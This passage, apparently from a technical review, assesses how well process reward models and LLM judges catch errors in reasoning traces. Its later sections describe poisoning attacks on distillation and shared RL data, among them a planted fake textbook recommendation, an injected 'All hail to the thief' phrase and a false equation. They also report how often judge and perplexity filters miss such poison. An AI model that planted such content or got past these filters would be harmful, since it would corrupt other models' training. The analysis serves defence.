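Even two scores on DeltaBench may not be comparable. He and colleagues measured GPT-4o's recall at 36.5%. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists results from a newer, different protocol. The model appears far better at finding errors under that protocol, recognising 57.9% of the wrong steps, but it recognised only 42.0% of the correct steps as correct.

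### What length does to a grader

Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative than comparisons across benchmarks. On DeltaBench, judges did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs did worse than judges on average, but their performance stayed about the same across trace lengths. He et al. attribute this stability to PRMs scoring sections one after another, whereas a judge has to process the whole trace before it answers.

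Longer traces probably also come from harder problems, so this comparison cannot show how much of the decline is due to length. Wang and colleagues, who ran the DeepSeek-V3.2 test above, came closer to isolating length with a synthetic arithmetic task called Number Triangle Summation, in which the depth of the calculation can vary while the type of operation stays the same. They corrupted half of the solutions and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct grade them all with two methods. One checks each block of reasoning only against what came before it, and the other, called PRO, also checks whether the block fits what comes next.

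| Size of the problem | Checking against earlier blocks only | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Both methods were almost perfect on the smallest problems and wrong about half the time on the largest. The individual operations were no harder on the large problems, so the drop comes from the growing number of operations and the links between them.

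The researchers attribute this to errors that often become visible only some way after they enter the trace. Suppose a solution assumes without justification that x is a whole number. The step may look harmless until, ten steps later, the solution rules out x = ½ for no good reason. A grader that reads the steps in order is likely to flag the later step, or neither. In a short solution, an error can affect only a few steps before it becomes visible.

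When a step is flagged, PRO therefore draws up a shortlist of steps that might have caused the problem. It rewrites each one and checks whether the new version fits the steps before and after it. An ordinary PRM cannot look ahead to later steps. Checking in both directions beat checking only earlier blocks by about ten points on the largest triangles, but had little or no advantage on the short GSM8K solutions.

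Stronger models seem to judge long traces better. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the records of AI agents that use tools, and examines the longest quarter of these records separately. Frontier models were generally more robust on those long records than small open models. One version of Gemini got substantially worse on them with its thinking mode off but remained fairly stable with it on.

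Graders can still miss many errors in long texts. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each text and pooled everything it flagged. It found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify's proofs, which average nine steps, but only about 60% of the known errors in full research papers. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the papers are also harder. Hard2Verify also counts every step that builds on an error as wrong, which gives a grader several chances to notice the same mistake.

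### Proofs by frontier models: Hard2Verify

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders can find the mistakes of strong models, rather than the weak ones used in ProcessBench. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. After removing badly formatted responses, they kept 200.

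Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, or over two and a half hours per solution, and marked 42% as wrong. They counted a step as correct only if it was justified as well as true. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The table uses the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench. In the last column, a grader is counted as correct if it rightly accepts or rejects a whole solution, even if it flags the wrong step, so that column is the better guide to a filter's performance.

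| Grader | Open weights? | F1, first error | F1, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 39.3 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Yes | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Yes | 45.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | 50.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | Yes | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | 2.5 | 28.2 |

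Pandit and colleagues conclude that open graders lag behind proprietary ones, apart from a few standouts. Those standouts matter to someone building a filter, because on whole solutions the small gpt-oss-20B came within about six points of GPT-5 and beat Claude Sonnet 4.

Graders that scored well on ProcessBench often scored much lower on the new proofs. The score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 to 37.3 for the Qwen team's larger PRM and from 58.0 to 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both sets of scores use the same formula, so the comparison is fair, although the new proofs are harder and more strictly labelled.

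Weak graders all erred by accepting too many steps. The worse a model performed overall, the closer it came to accepting every sound step and catching no wrong ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then claimed that it held in general. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved the step, but the human annotators did not. A weak grader used to filter hard material would therefore discard little and make the data look cleaner than they are.

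Voting does not fix this. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify in thinking mode and prompted it to be critical. A majority vote over eight runs raised the share of sound solutions it accepted from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of first errors it located rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Longer thinking worked better. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B from its low to its high reasoning setting, its F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Combining up to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss model made almost no difference.

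Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge may lean towards a verdict before it writes out its check of a step. In their examples, when Qwen3-8B wrongly approved a step, it often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. They compared the model's internal state just before it correctly rejected wrong steps with its state just before it wrongly accepted them, and added the average difference to its state as it graded new solutions. At the best setting, the model passed a third fewer flawed MATH solutions as fully correct.

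Applying the adjustment to every solution also led to more false rejects. A selective version, which first estimates whether the solution is likely to be correct, raised the first-error F1 of a specialised 20-billion-parameter grader on Hard2Verify from 41.5 to 51.1. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so it works only with open models.

Results from 2026 are better, but graders still miss errors. GPT-5.4 mini found 90% of wrong steps, far more than the weaker graders did, but Barkallah and colleagues report precision and recall, so their result does not fit into the table above. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors in other proofs. A model's skill at solving problems therefore does not reliably predict its skill at checking solutions.

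### Grading one's own traces

Models may be worse at judging their own traces, which is a reason to avoid using the same model as both teacher and judge. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also did worse on their own.

This may be because DeepSeek-R1's traces are harder for any model to grade, rather than because models favour their own work. Only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors were calculation errors, the type that graders find most easily, compared with 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's.

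The Hard2Verify results point to both explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each caught the smallest share of wrong steps when grading Gemini's solutions. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which suggests that it is more likely to accept arguments in its own style.

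Using a different model as the judge avoids the second problem but not the first. A strong teacher's traces will contain fewer mistakes, and those that remain will be harder to find.

### How reliable are the human labels?

All of these error rates depend on the human labels being correct, but experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because of such disagreement. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% of the sound ones. Even on GSM8K, they agreed on only two-thirds of the flawed solutions.

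A grader that names a neighbouring step gets no credit, even when some of the experts also chose that step, so the scores overstate how often graders miss errors. But a real corpus contains hard cases like the discarded ones, and a filter has to keep or reject them, so its error rate on that corpus may be higher than on the benchmark.

Human graders also miss errors, as they did in nine of the 20 proofs mentioned earlier that GPT-5 had rejected. As judges improve, more of their apparent false rejects may turn out to be correct because the labels were wrong.

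Labels also depend on what counts as an error. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeltaBench's labels leave out mistakes that the trace may correct later. For that study, annotators relabelled 13 of the traces sentence by sentence and counted such mistakes as errors. On the new labels, GPT-5 scored an F1 of only 4.4 out of 100 with DeltaBench's prompt adapted to sentences. Thirteen traces are too few for a firm estimate, and finding the exact sentence is much harder than finding the right section. A developer who wants to keep examples of self-correction would also prefer a grader that ignores repaired mistakes, but such a grader would score badly on these labels.

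## Do the graders notice steps that are wrong but look right?

Some wrong steps read just like correct ones. One example is the false identity in the cosine solution described earlier, which Zheng and colleagues reproduce in full.

The step begins with a true statement, that the cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(360° − θ). That formula would turn the solution's 208° into the correct answer, 152°. But the solution uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has only one number wrong and looks familiar because the same formula is true of the sine. This gives cos(−28°), which the next step correctly turns into cos 28°, and 28 is within the required range.

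A grader that only checks whether each line looks like ordinary trigonometry will miss the error. To catch it, the grader has to test the formula, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with an angle of 30°.

### Errors planted in correct solutions

To measure how well graders find different kinds of error, researchers plant errors in solutions. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained one of eight types of flaw. A ninth category consists of 165 correct solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, and its solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the edits, so some labels are probably unreliable.

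In one example, the task is to compute a product of four cosine terms. The solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. It then uses the formula for the *sum* of two sines and miscalculates the sum as √2 (it is about 1.31). After a remark that this doesn't help, it gives the answer as 1/8 anyway. An answer check would keep this trace because the final answer is correct. Eight of the steps are labelled wrong, and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored seven of them at least 64 out of 100. A Gemini 2.0 model approved the miscalculation, while GPT-4o flagged all eight steps. One of the eight is the sum formula, which is true but irrelevant, so accepting a step that this benchmark labels wrong is not always a clear mistake.

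Song and colleagues score graders with

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(sound steps)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is calculated once for finding wrong steps and once for recognising sound ones. The published results match a weight of 0.5 for each score.

The category closest to the cosine error is "deception resistance", in which GPT-4o subtly altered a true statement so that it still looked true. Humans scored 82.1, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM 71.2, and DeepSeek-R1 68.0. The human score is a rough guide because it comes from one volunteer who graded 50 solutions. To save money, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 problems, about 48 of them in this category.

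These scores make the graders look better than they are. Most steps are sound, so a grader that approved every step in this category would still score about 45. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 came close to doing that, catching 1.0% of the wrong steps and scoring 46.8.

The share of wrong steps caught is easier to interpret:

| Type of planted flaw | Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
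|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 5.4% | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| Circular reasoning | 22.8% | 66.2% | 57.3% |
| Missing condition | 24.1% | 34.7% | 43.7% |
| Subtly altered statement | 44.3% | 39.3% | 54.1% |
| Statement contrary to fact | 50.6% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.5% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Rule from another field or case | 58.7% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| False claim made with great confidence | 64.1% | 56.5% | 78.1% |

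The PRM missed more than half of the subtly altered steps. It did better on first errors, catching the first wrong step in 55.9% of flawed traces, so a filter that drops every trace with a flagged step would remove at least that share of them.

All three graders had trouble with missing conditions. A step that omits a condition may contain no false statement, so the grader has to notice that something is absent. The PRM's very low score on redundant steps matters less, because redundant steps waste the student's training but don't teach it anything false. That low score pulls down the PRM's overall PRMScore of 68.2, which therefore understates how well the PRM finds real errors.

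Song and colleagues also built a version with physics, chemistry and biology problems. They report that PRMs generally did worse on it, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM did slightly better, scoring 77 to 78 on subtly altered statements. The solutions in this version have only about seven steps and more errors each, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for mathematics.

### Do graders lean towards accepting?

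Most graders did very well on the 165 correct solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 99.4, several judges scored 100, and the human score was 96.2. A near-perfect score here does not show that a grader understands the reasoning, because the small distilled model that caught 1.0% of the subtly altered steps also scored 100.

A better test compares how often a grader accepts correct steps with how often it catches wrong ones. The table shows both rates for all of PRMBench.

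| Grader | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval PRM, 7 billion parameters | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (judge) | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 83.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 51.5% | 61.1% |

All the graders except the Math-Shepherd PRM lean towards accepting steps. The judges show less of this bias than the better PRMs, but they flag more sound steps as wrong. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer judges have probably improved in both respects.

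Whether a PRM tends to accept or reject steps depends partly on its threshold. Song and colleagues published two sets of results for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM. In one, it accepted 30.1% of sound steps and caught 79.7% of wrong ones. In the other, it accepted 88.5% of sound steps and caught 42.7% of wrong ones. They do not explain the difference, but a different threshold could produce it.

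The best-of-eight test does not reveal this weakness, as in the Qwen team's comparison of labels. Song and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem from MATH and OlympiadBench, and found almost no relationship between how often a PRM chose a right answer and its PRMScore. Of the seven PRMs they compared, Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore (47.0) but chose a right answer slightly more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which had the highest.

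### Which kinds of reasoning hide errors best?

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur. They trained a model to write solutions in which every step uses one of six kinds of reasoning, then used GPT-4o to plant errors of 20 types. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only the edited solutions that looked plausible but contained the intended error. This left 2,995 flawed solutions, averaging 8.7 steps.

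The table gives simple averages of the PRMScores for the error types within each role. The third column shows the average position of the first wrong step.

| Role of the step | What it does | First wrong step | Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion parameters | o3-mini (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Restates the problem | 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
| Decomposition | Splits it into parts or makes a plan | 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
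| Regathering | Collects relevant facts and principles | 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from a premise | 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Verification | Checks earlier work | 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Integration | Combines conclusions into an answer | 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Both graders were clearly worse at catching errors in understanding and planning than errors in deduction. In one example, the plan for solving a differential equation left out the known point needed to find the constant C. The PRM did not flag the faulty plan at step 2, but it did flag a deduction at step 5 that was affected by it. As with other misplaced flags, this matters mainly for a filter that cuts or masks individual steps.

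The researchers suggest that training sets for PRMs contain too few planning steps and too many deductions. This is plausible and fits DeltaBench's finding that graders miss strategy errors more often than calculation errors. But the position of the errors may explain part of the gap. A misread problem comes at the start and affects everything after it, so these traces average 4.2 wrong steps, compared with 2.0 for traces with integration errors. Many of those later steps follow correctly from the misreading, but a grader that accepts them loses points.

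The graders again tended to accept wrong steps. The Qwen PRM correctly classified 90.8% of the sound steps but only 42.9% of the wrong ones, while the judges caught between 57.5% and 69.0% of the wrong ones. The judges also wrongly flagged about one sound step in six. If they did the same on fully sound traces, the minimum rule would reject many of them, but the benchmark contains no such traces to test this.

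### Do PRMs detect fluency or logic?

Tiwari and colleagues argue that current PRMs mainly detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench problems and solutions in eight ways. Four edits keep the meaning, so a good PRM should ignore them. The other four should lower the score it gives. The table shows the average change in the trace's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

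| Edit | Qwen team's PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

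Rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, but neither PRM penalised all the harmful edits. In one example of a swapped question, a trace about how far Jeff walks to work is paired with a question about the length of a rope. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Qwen PRM's score often stayed high in such cases, while the Skywork PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8. But in their appendix, the Skywork PRM's score fell by less on average than the Qwen PRM's, which doesn't fit this description. Both average drops were so small that both PRMs must have still given many mismatched traces high scores.

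This weakness is not very serious for a filter, because a trace that answers the wrong question will almost always have the wrong final answer, and an answer check would remove it.

Invented assumptions are more worrying because they can leave the final answer unchanged. In one edited solution, a step about a remainder now includes the unsupported claim that a and b are both greater than 20. The Skywork PRM's average score fell by only 0.15 after such edits. The Qwen PRM's score often fell by almost the full 1 point, but it hardly changed for a substantial minority of traces.

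The claim about fluency goes further than these results support. The researchers changed the numbers in Jeff's question from 3 miles and 5 days to 8 miles and 7 days and left the trace unchanged. A PRM that scored only fluency would have given the trace the same score, but the Qwen PRM's average score fell by 0.85, so it must have been comparing the trace with the question.

Another explanation for the Skywork PRM's weak response to invented assumptions is that the researchers used its last-step score, which estimates the chance of success. An invented assumption hardly affects that chance if the rest of the solution ignores it.

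This part of the study covers only two PRMs, both small and both for mathematics. The results show that PRMs can miss serious flaws in well-written text, and that different PRMs miss different flaws. Further experiments showed that optimising for a high PRM score can raise the score without making the reasoning correct, which is also a concern with poisoned traces.

### Training against a generator of wrong steps

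One remedy is to train PRMs on errors that are hard for them to spot. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and the PRM judges whether the result is right. The PRM earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator's reward depends on both the step and the verdict:

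| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Still right | Either | −1 |

A program determines whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing its formulas, numbers and units with those of the original. It also requires the new step to stay close to the original, so the generator cannot succeed with nonsense. The generator and the PRM take turns training, with five updates per turn. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator.

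The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem involves a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged them with equal weight to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

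Juneja and colleagues measured the benefit mainly by having PRMs guide other models as they solved problems. They report that their PRM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. However, a simple average of the paper's individual results across the four solver models gives smaller gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench.

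The best-of-eight results show that better guidance does not necessarily mean better filtering. Some direct evidence comes from part of the PRM800K test set, where the new PRM matched human labels more often than the competing PRMs did. In another example, a solution evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1, which amounts to dividing by zero. The new PRM flagged this solution, while a competing PRM approved it.

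The new PRM still failed to notice when a proof used a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted a proof that applies Jensen's inequality to x/(1 + x²) for positive numbers that add up to 3. The inequality requires a concave function, and this one is concave only up to √3, about 1.73, while one of the numbers could be larger. The proof's conclusion is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the gap. Graders also found this kind of flaw, a missing condition, very hard to detect in PRMBench. The researchers suspect that their generator is too small a model to produce such errors often. The method may also do little to help the PRM detect bad plans, because the generator changes only one step at a time and has to stay close to the original.

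### Teaching a PRM types of error

A PRM is normally trained to detect wrong steps without identifying the type of error. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called PathFinder-PRM to identify the type of error before judging the step. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a bad calculation, and whether the step conflicts with the problem or earlier steps. It then uses those two predictions in a second pass to judge the step overall.

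The training set has about 400,000 traces, mostly from PRM800K. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 added the error types. Steps that human labellers marked "neutral" count as free of errors but still get a negative overall label. Most earlier work treats these steps as good.

PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for the Qwen team's PRM of the same size. Most of the gain came from redundant and circular steps, where its average score was almost seven points higher. The negative labels for neutral steps may partly explain this. The two PRMs scored almost the same on the four categories that cover factual errors, contradictions, misapplied rules and overconfident claims. PathFinder-PRM did worse on ProcessBench, with an average F1 of 69.5 against 73.5, but it was trained on far less data.

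Separating the error types contributed little. When Pala and colleagues merged the two types into one, the PRMBench score fell by 0.4 points. When they had the model predict the errors and the overall verdict in a single pass, the score fell by 2.8 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from looking for errors before judging the step, much as judges do better when they write out their check first.

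The method looks better when the models being compared have similar amounts of training data. A version of PathFinder-PRM trained only on PRM800K traces beat an ordinary PRM trained on PRM800K by 6.7 points on both PRMBench and ProcessBench. But among the eight types of planted flaw in PRMBench, the score improved least for subtly altered statements, from 64.0 to 66.6.

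## Do the graders catch traces that someone has tampered with?

A careful grader can find a subtly altered formula because the formula is wrong, even if the error is hard to spot. Planted content, however, may contain no mistake that a grader could find. In the chemistry attack described at the start, a solution can reach the right answer by valid steps and also recommend a textbook that does not exist. A grader that cannot look up the title cannot check whether the book is real.

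### Why a correctness label does not cover planted content

The recommendation would probably pass under both human and Monte Carlo step labels. A person following the PRM800K rules might well mark it neutral, and most PRMs treat neutral steps as good. Mentioning a book hardly changes a completer's chance of reaching the right answer, so a Monte Carlo label would stay positive.

To catch the recommendation, a grader has to judge whether the text belongs in the trace, which is different from checking whether it is correct. Judging this is hard because untampered traces often contain detours. A model may recall a loosely related fact, try a method and abandon it, or comment on the question.

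A developer who knew the attacker's goal could search for it. For example, a text search would find every mention of "bs5", the unverified package in the programming attack. But the developer usually does not know the goal, so the filter has to detect anything out of place.

### A judge tested on poisoned traces

Chaudhari and colleagues tested such a filter on 100 poisoned traces and 100 randomly selected clean ones. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the question, reasoning and answer, and rated their consistency from 1 to 10. They instructed it to look for logical inconsistencies, breaks in the flow and irrelevant tangents, but not to penalise approaches that were reasonable to consider, even if they were not the best.

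The attack had a cruder version, in which the planted material stands apart from the original reasoning, and a subtler one, in which it blends in. At a threshold that discarded 2% of the clean traces, the judge caught only 4% of the poisoned ones. At a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean traces, it caught 41% of the cruder kind and 18% of the subtler kind.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 traces, 10 of which are poisoned, as in most of the researchers' experiments.

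| Filter | Poisoned traces left | Clean traces discarded | Poisoned share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 2% false rejects | 9.6 | 20 | 0.98% |
| 14% false rejects, subtler poison | 8.2 | 139 | 0.95% |
| 14% false rejects, cruder poison | 5.9 | 139 | 0.69% |

Against the subtler poison, the looser filter throws away 139 clean traces to remove about two poisoned ones, and the poisoned share hardly falls. If b is the share of poisoned traces before filtering, r the filter's recall and f its false-reject rate, the share afterwards is

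b(1 − r) / [ b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f) ]

When b is small, this is close to b(1 − r)/(1 − f), so the filter helps only if r is much larger than f. A filter that discarded 14% of all traces at random would catch 14% of the poisoned ones. The judge caught 18%, but with only 100 poisoned traces in the test, that difference could easily be due to chance. To cut the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1% at the same false-reject rate, the judge would have to catch about 91% of the poisoned traces.

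The poisoned traces that remain matter because the attack works with only a few. After training on a dataset with 10 poisoned traces in 1,000, a 14-billion-parameter student recommended the fake textbook in about 79% of its answers to relevant questions. The attack succeeded more often as the poisoned share rose, so removing two of the ten would probably weaken it slightly. Further training on clean data barely helped, lowering the success rate from 81% to 80% in one test.

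The developer would not detect the tampering from ordinary benchmarks either. In the experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, the poisoned student scored higher than the untrained model on all three tests of mathematics and science, because most of the dataset was sound.

All the poisoned traces were about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crosswords, so the rates could partly reflect how the judge rates chemistry. The rates also seem to apply to the harder case, in which the planted content is about chemistry too. When the researchers planted advice about online privacy in chemistry traces, the judge scored even the subtler version lower than clean traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

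Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than discarding traces at random.

### Honest traces also look inconsistent

A second test shows why false rejects are so common. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned traces that drift from the question to a different problem. They used DeepSeek-R1 to filter the traces by flagging logical inconsistencies and breaks in the reasoning.

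The judge flagged 63.8% of the traces in one poisoned set, but its detection rate varied widely between sets. It also flagged 43.9% of the traces in s1K, a popular clean dataset. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 traces were poisoned, the judge would discard about 435 clean traces and keep three or four poisoned ones.

These false alarms may be reasonable, because the clean traces do contain mistakes and detours, which the judge had been told to report. Foerster and colleagues point out that such traces are still valuable for training.

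They then tried to separate harmless inconsistencies from malicious ones by having DeepSeek-R1 sort its one-sentence explanations into groups. For a mixture of 210 poisoned and 210 clean traces, the groups had labels such as incorrect calculations and contradictions in reasoning. These labels don't identify an attack, and the researchers concluded that a developer would need to know beforehand what the poison looked like.

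The researchers also spread the poison over many traces, so that no single trace contained all of it. A judge that evaluates one trace at a time cannot detect such a pattern.

### A judge that caught most of the poison

The best result for a judge comes from reinforcement learning that several participants share. Each participant uses a model to write solutions and sends them to the others, and everyone trains on the combined set. The reward normally depends only on the format and the final answer, but it applies to the whole solution. If a solution with planted text has the right answer, training therefore reinforces the planted text too.

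In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed that one dishonest participant in four can easily exploit this. In one attack, the poisoned solutions contained the irrelevant phrase "All hail to the thief". Within about 40 rounds of training, the honest participants' models were adding it to almost all of their solutions. In another, the poisoned solutions stated that 2 and 2 make 5, and the attack's success rate reached about 90%.

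As a defence, the researchers had a judge check whether each solution was correct and free of malicious content. They multiplied the usual reward by the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, so a rejected solution received no reward. To measure the judge's accuracy, they collected 100 poisoned solutions for each of the two attacks, ran the judge four times on each, and compared the results with its verdicts on honest solutions from GSM8K. They tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes as the judge.

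| Judge | Irrelevant phrase accepted | False equation accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 86% | 19.4% | 95% |
| 14 billion parameters, reasoning first | 3.75% | 1.5% | 74.75% |
| 7 billion parameters, reasoning first | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, reasoning first | 37% | 1.2% | 96% |

When the 14-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning, it detected the phrase far more often, but it also began to reject a quarter of the untampered solutions. The researchers had already excluded the GSM8K solutions in which the judge found real mistakes, so these rejections were false alarms.

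If 10 of 1,000 solutions were poisoned, this judge would leave fewer than one of them on average, and the poisoned share would fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Unlike the filter in the chemistry test, it would be an effective defence, but it would also discard about 250 clean solutions, which is a large loss for a fixed dataset.

The largest judge was the best at catching the false equation but missed the irrelevant phrase in more than a third of cases. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate on the mathematics and ignore unrelated additions. If so, a stronger judge could be worse at noticing some kinds of planted content, unless the prompt draws attention to them.

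During training, the 14-billion-parameter judge completely stopped both the attack with the phrase and one that added an unwanted library to programs. The false equation still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. It may have spread because this kind of training scores each solution relative to others for the same problem, so if the judge rejects most of a group, a poisoned solution that gets through receives an unusually large reward.

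The judge could not stop an attack that made the models write needlessly long solutions, because those solutions were correct. The researchers recommend a length limit, but one would be hard to set for a distillation dataset in which untampered traces reach 15,000 tokens.

They also tested a check that takes less compute and uses no judge. If every participant has the same model, each can verify that every token in a solution is among the 50 that the model ranks as most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the unwanted library, but not the false equation or the long solutions. It can detect a short insertion that perplexity misses, because perplexity averages over the whole text. A developer might adapt it to a downloaded dataset, but would need the teacher's weights and the settings that produced the traces.

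### Why visible tampering is easier to catch

Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, yet it caught far fewer poisoned texts. The difference must come mainly from the texts and the instructions. A GSM8K solution is a few lines long, and a phrase about a thief doesn't belong in it. The false equation is an ordinary error that judges already check for. The prompt also included a direct question about malicious content.

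The chemistry traces were much longer, and the planted material suited the subject. Their judge was also told to tolerate reasonable side branches, as a filter must to keep untampered traces. No study has yet run the same judge on both kinds of poison, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

Blagoev and colleagues did not design any of their attacks to get past a judge. They note that an attacker could add text that manipulates the judge into accepting a solution, and they leave this to future work. The 3.75% figure is therefore likely too optimistic against a determined attacker.

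### Traces altered to hinder distillation

Developers sometimes tamper with their own teacher model's traces to keep competitors from copying the model by training on its output. The altered traces still have the right answers, but their text is bad training material. Anyone who collects them has the same problem as the victim of an attack.

Tampered traces can severely damage a student model that trains on them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite a teacher's traces. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on the original traces solved 57.7% of GSM8K problems, while one trained on the rewritten traces solved 8.6%.

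To see how noticeable the changes were, the researchers used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to rate 150 traces from MATH for coherence, naturalness and readability. They compared two kinds of rewriting with two older methods, Antidistillation Sampling and DOGe, which change how the teacher model selects words.

| Version of the traces | Judge's average rating (1 to 5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
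| Original | 4.01 | 2.33 |
| Rewritten with an optimised instruction | 3.83 | 3.79 |
| Rewritten with a simple instruction | 3.09 | 4.24 |
| Antidistillation Sampling | 2.71 | 2.31 |
| DOGe | 2.40 | 1.42 |

The small judge clearly detected the older methods but rated the optimised rewriting almost as highly as the originals. That rewriting also harmed student models the most, so in this comparison a trace's apparent quality was a poor predictor of its value for training.

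Filtering by perplexity would fail in a different way. The two versions that the judge rated lowest have lower perplexity than the originals because they often repeat words, which makes them easy to predict. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would keep them and discard some of the rewritten traces.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can defeat the older methods by asking a small model to flag altered traces. In their test, Qwen3 8B gave original MATH traces an average of 4.62 out of 5. Its average for traces produced with Antidistillation Sampling ranged from 4.44 at the weakest setting to 2.97 at the strongest.

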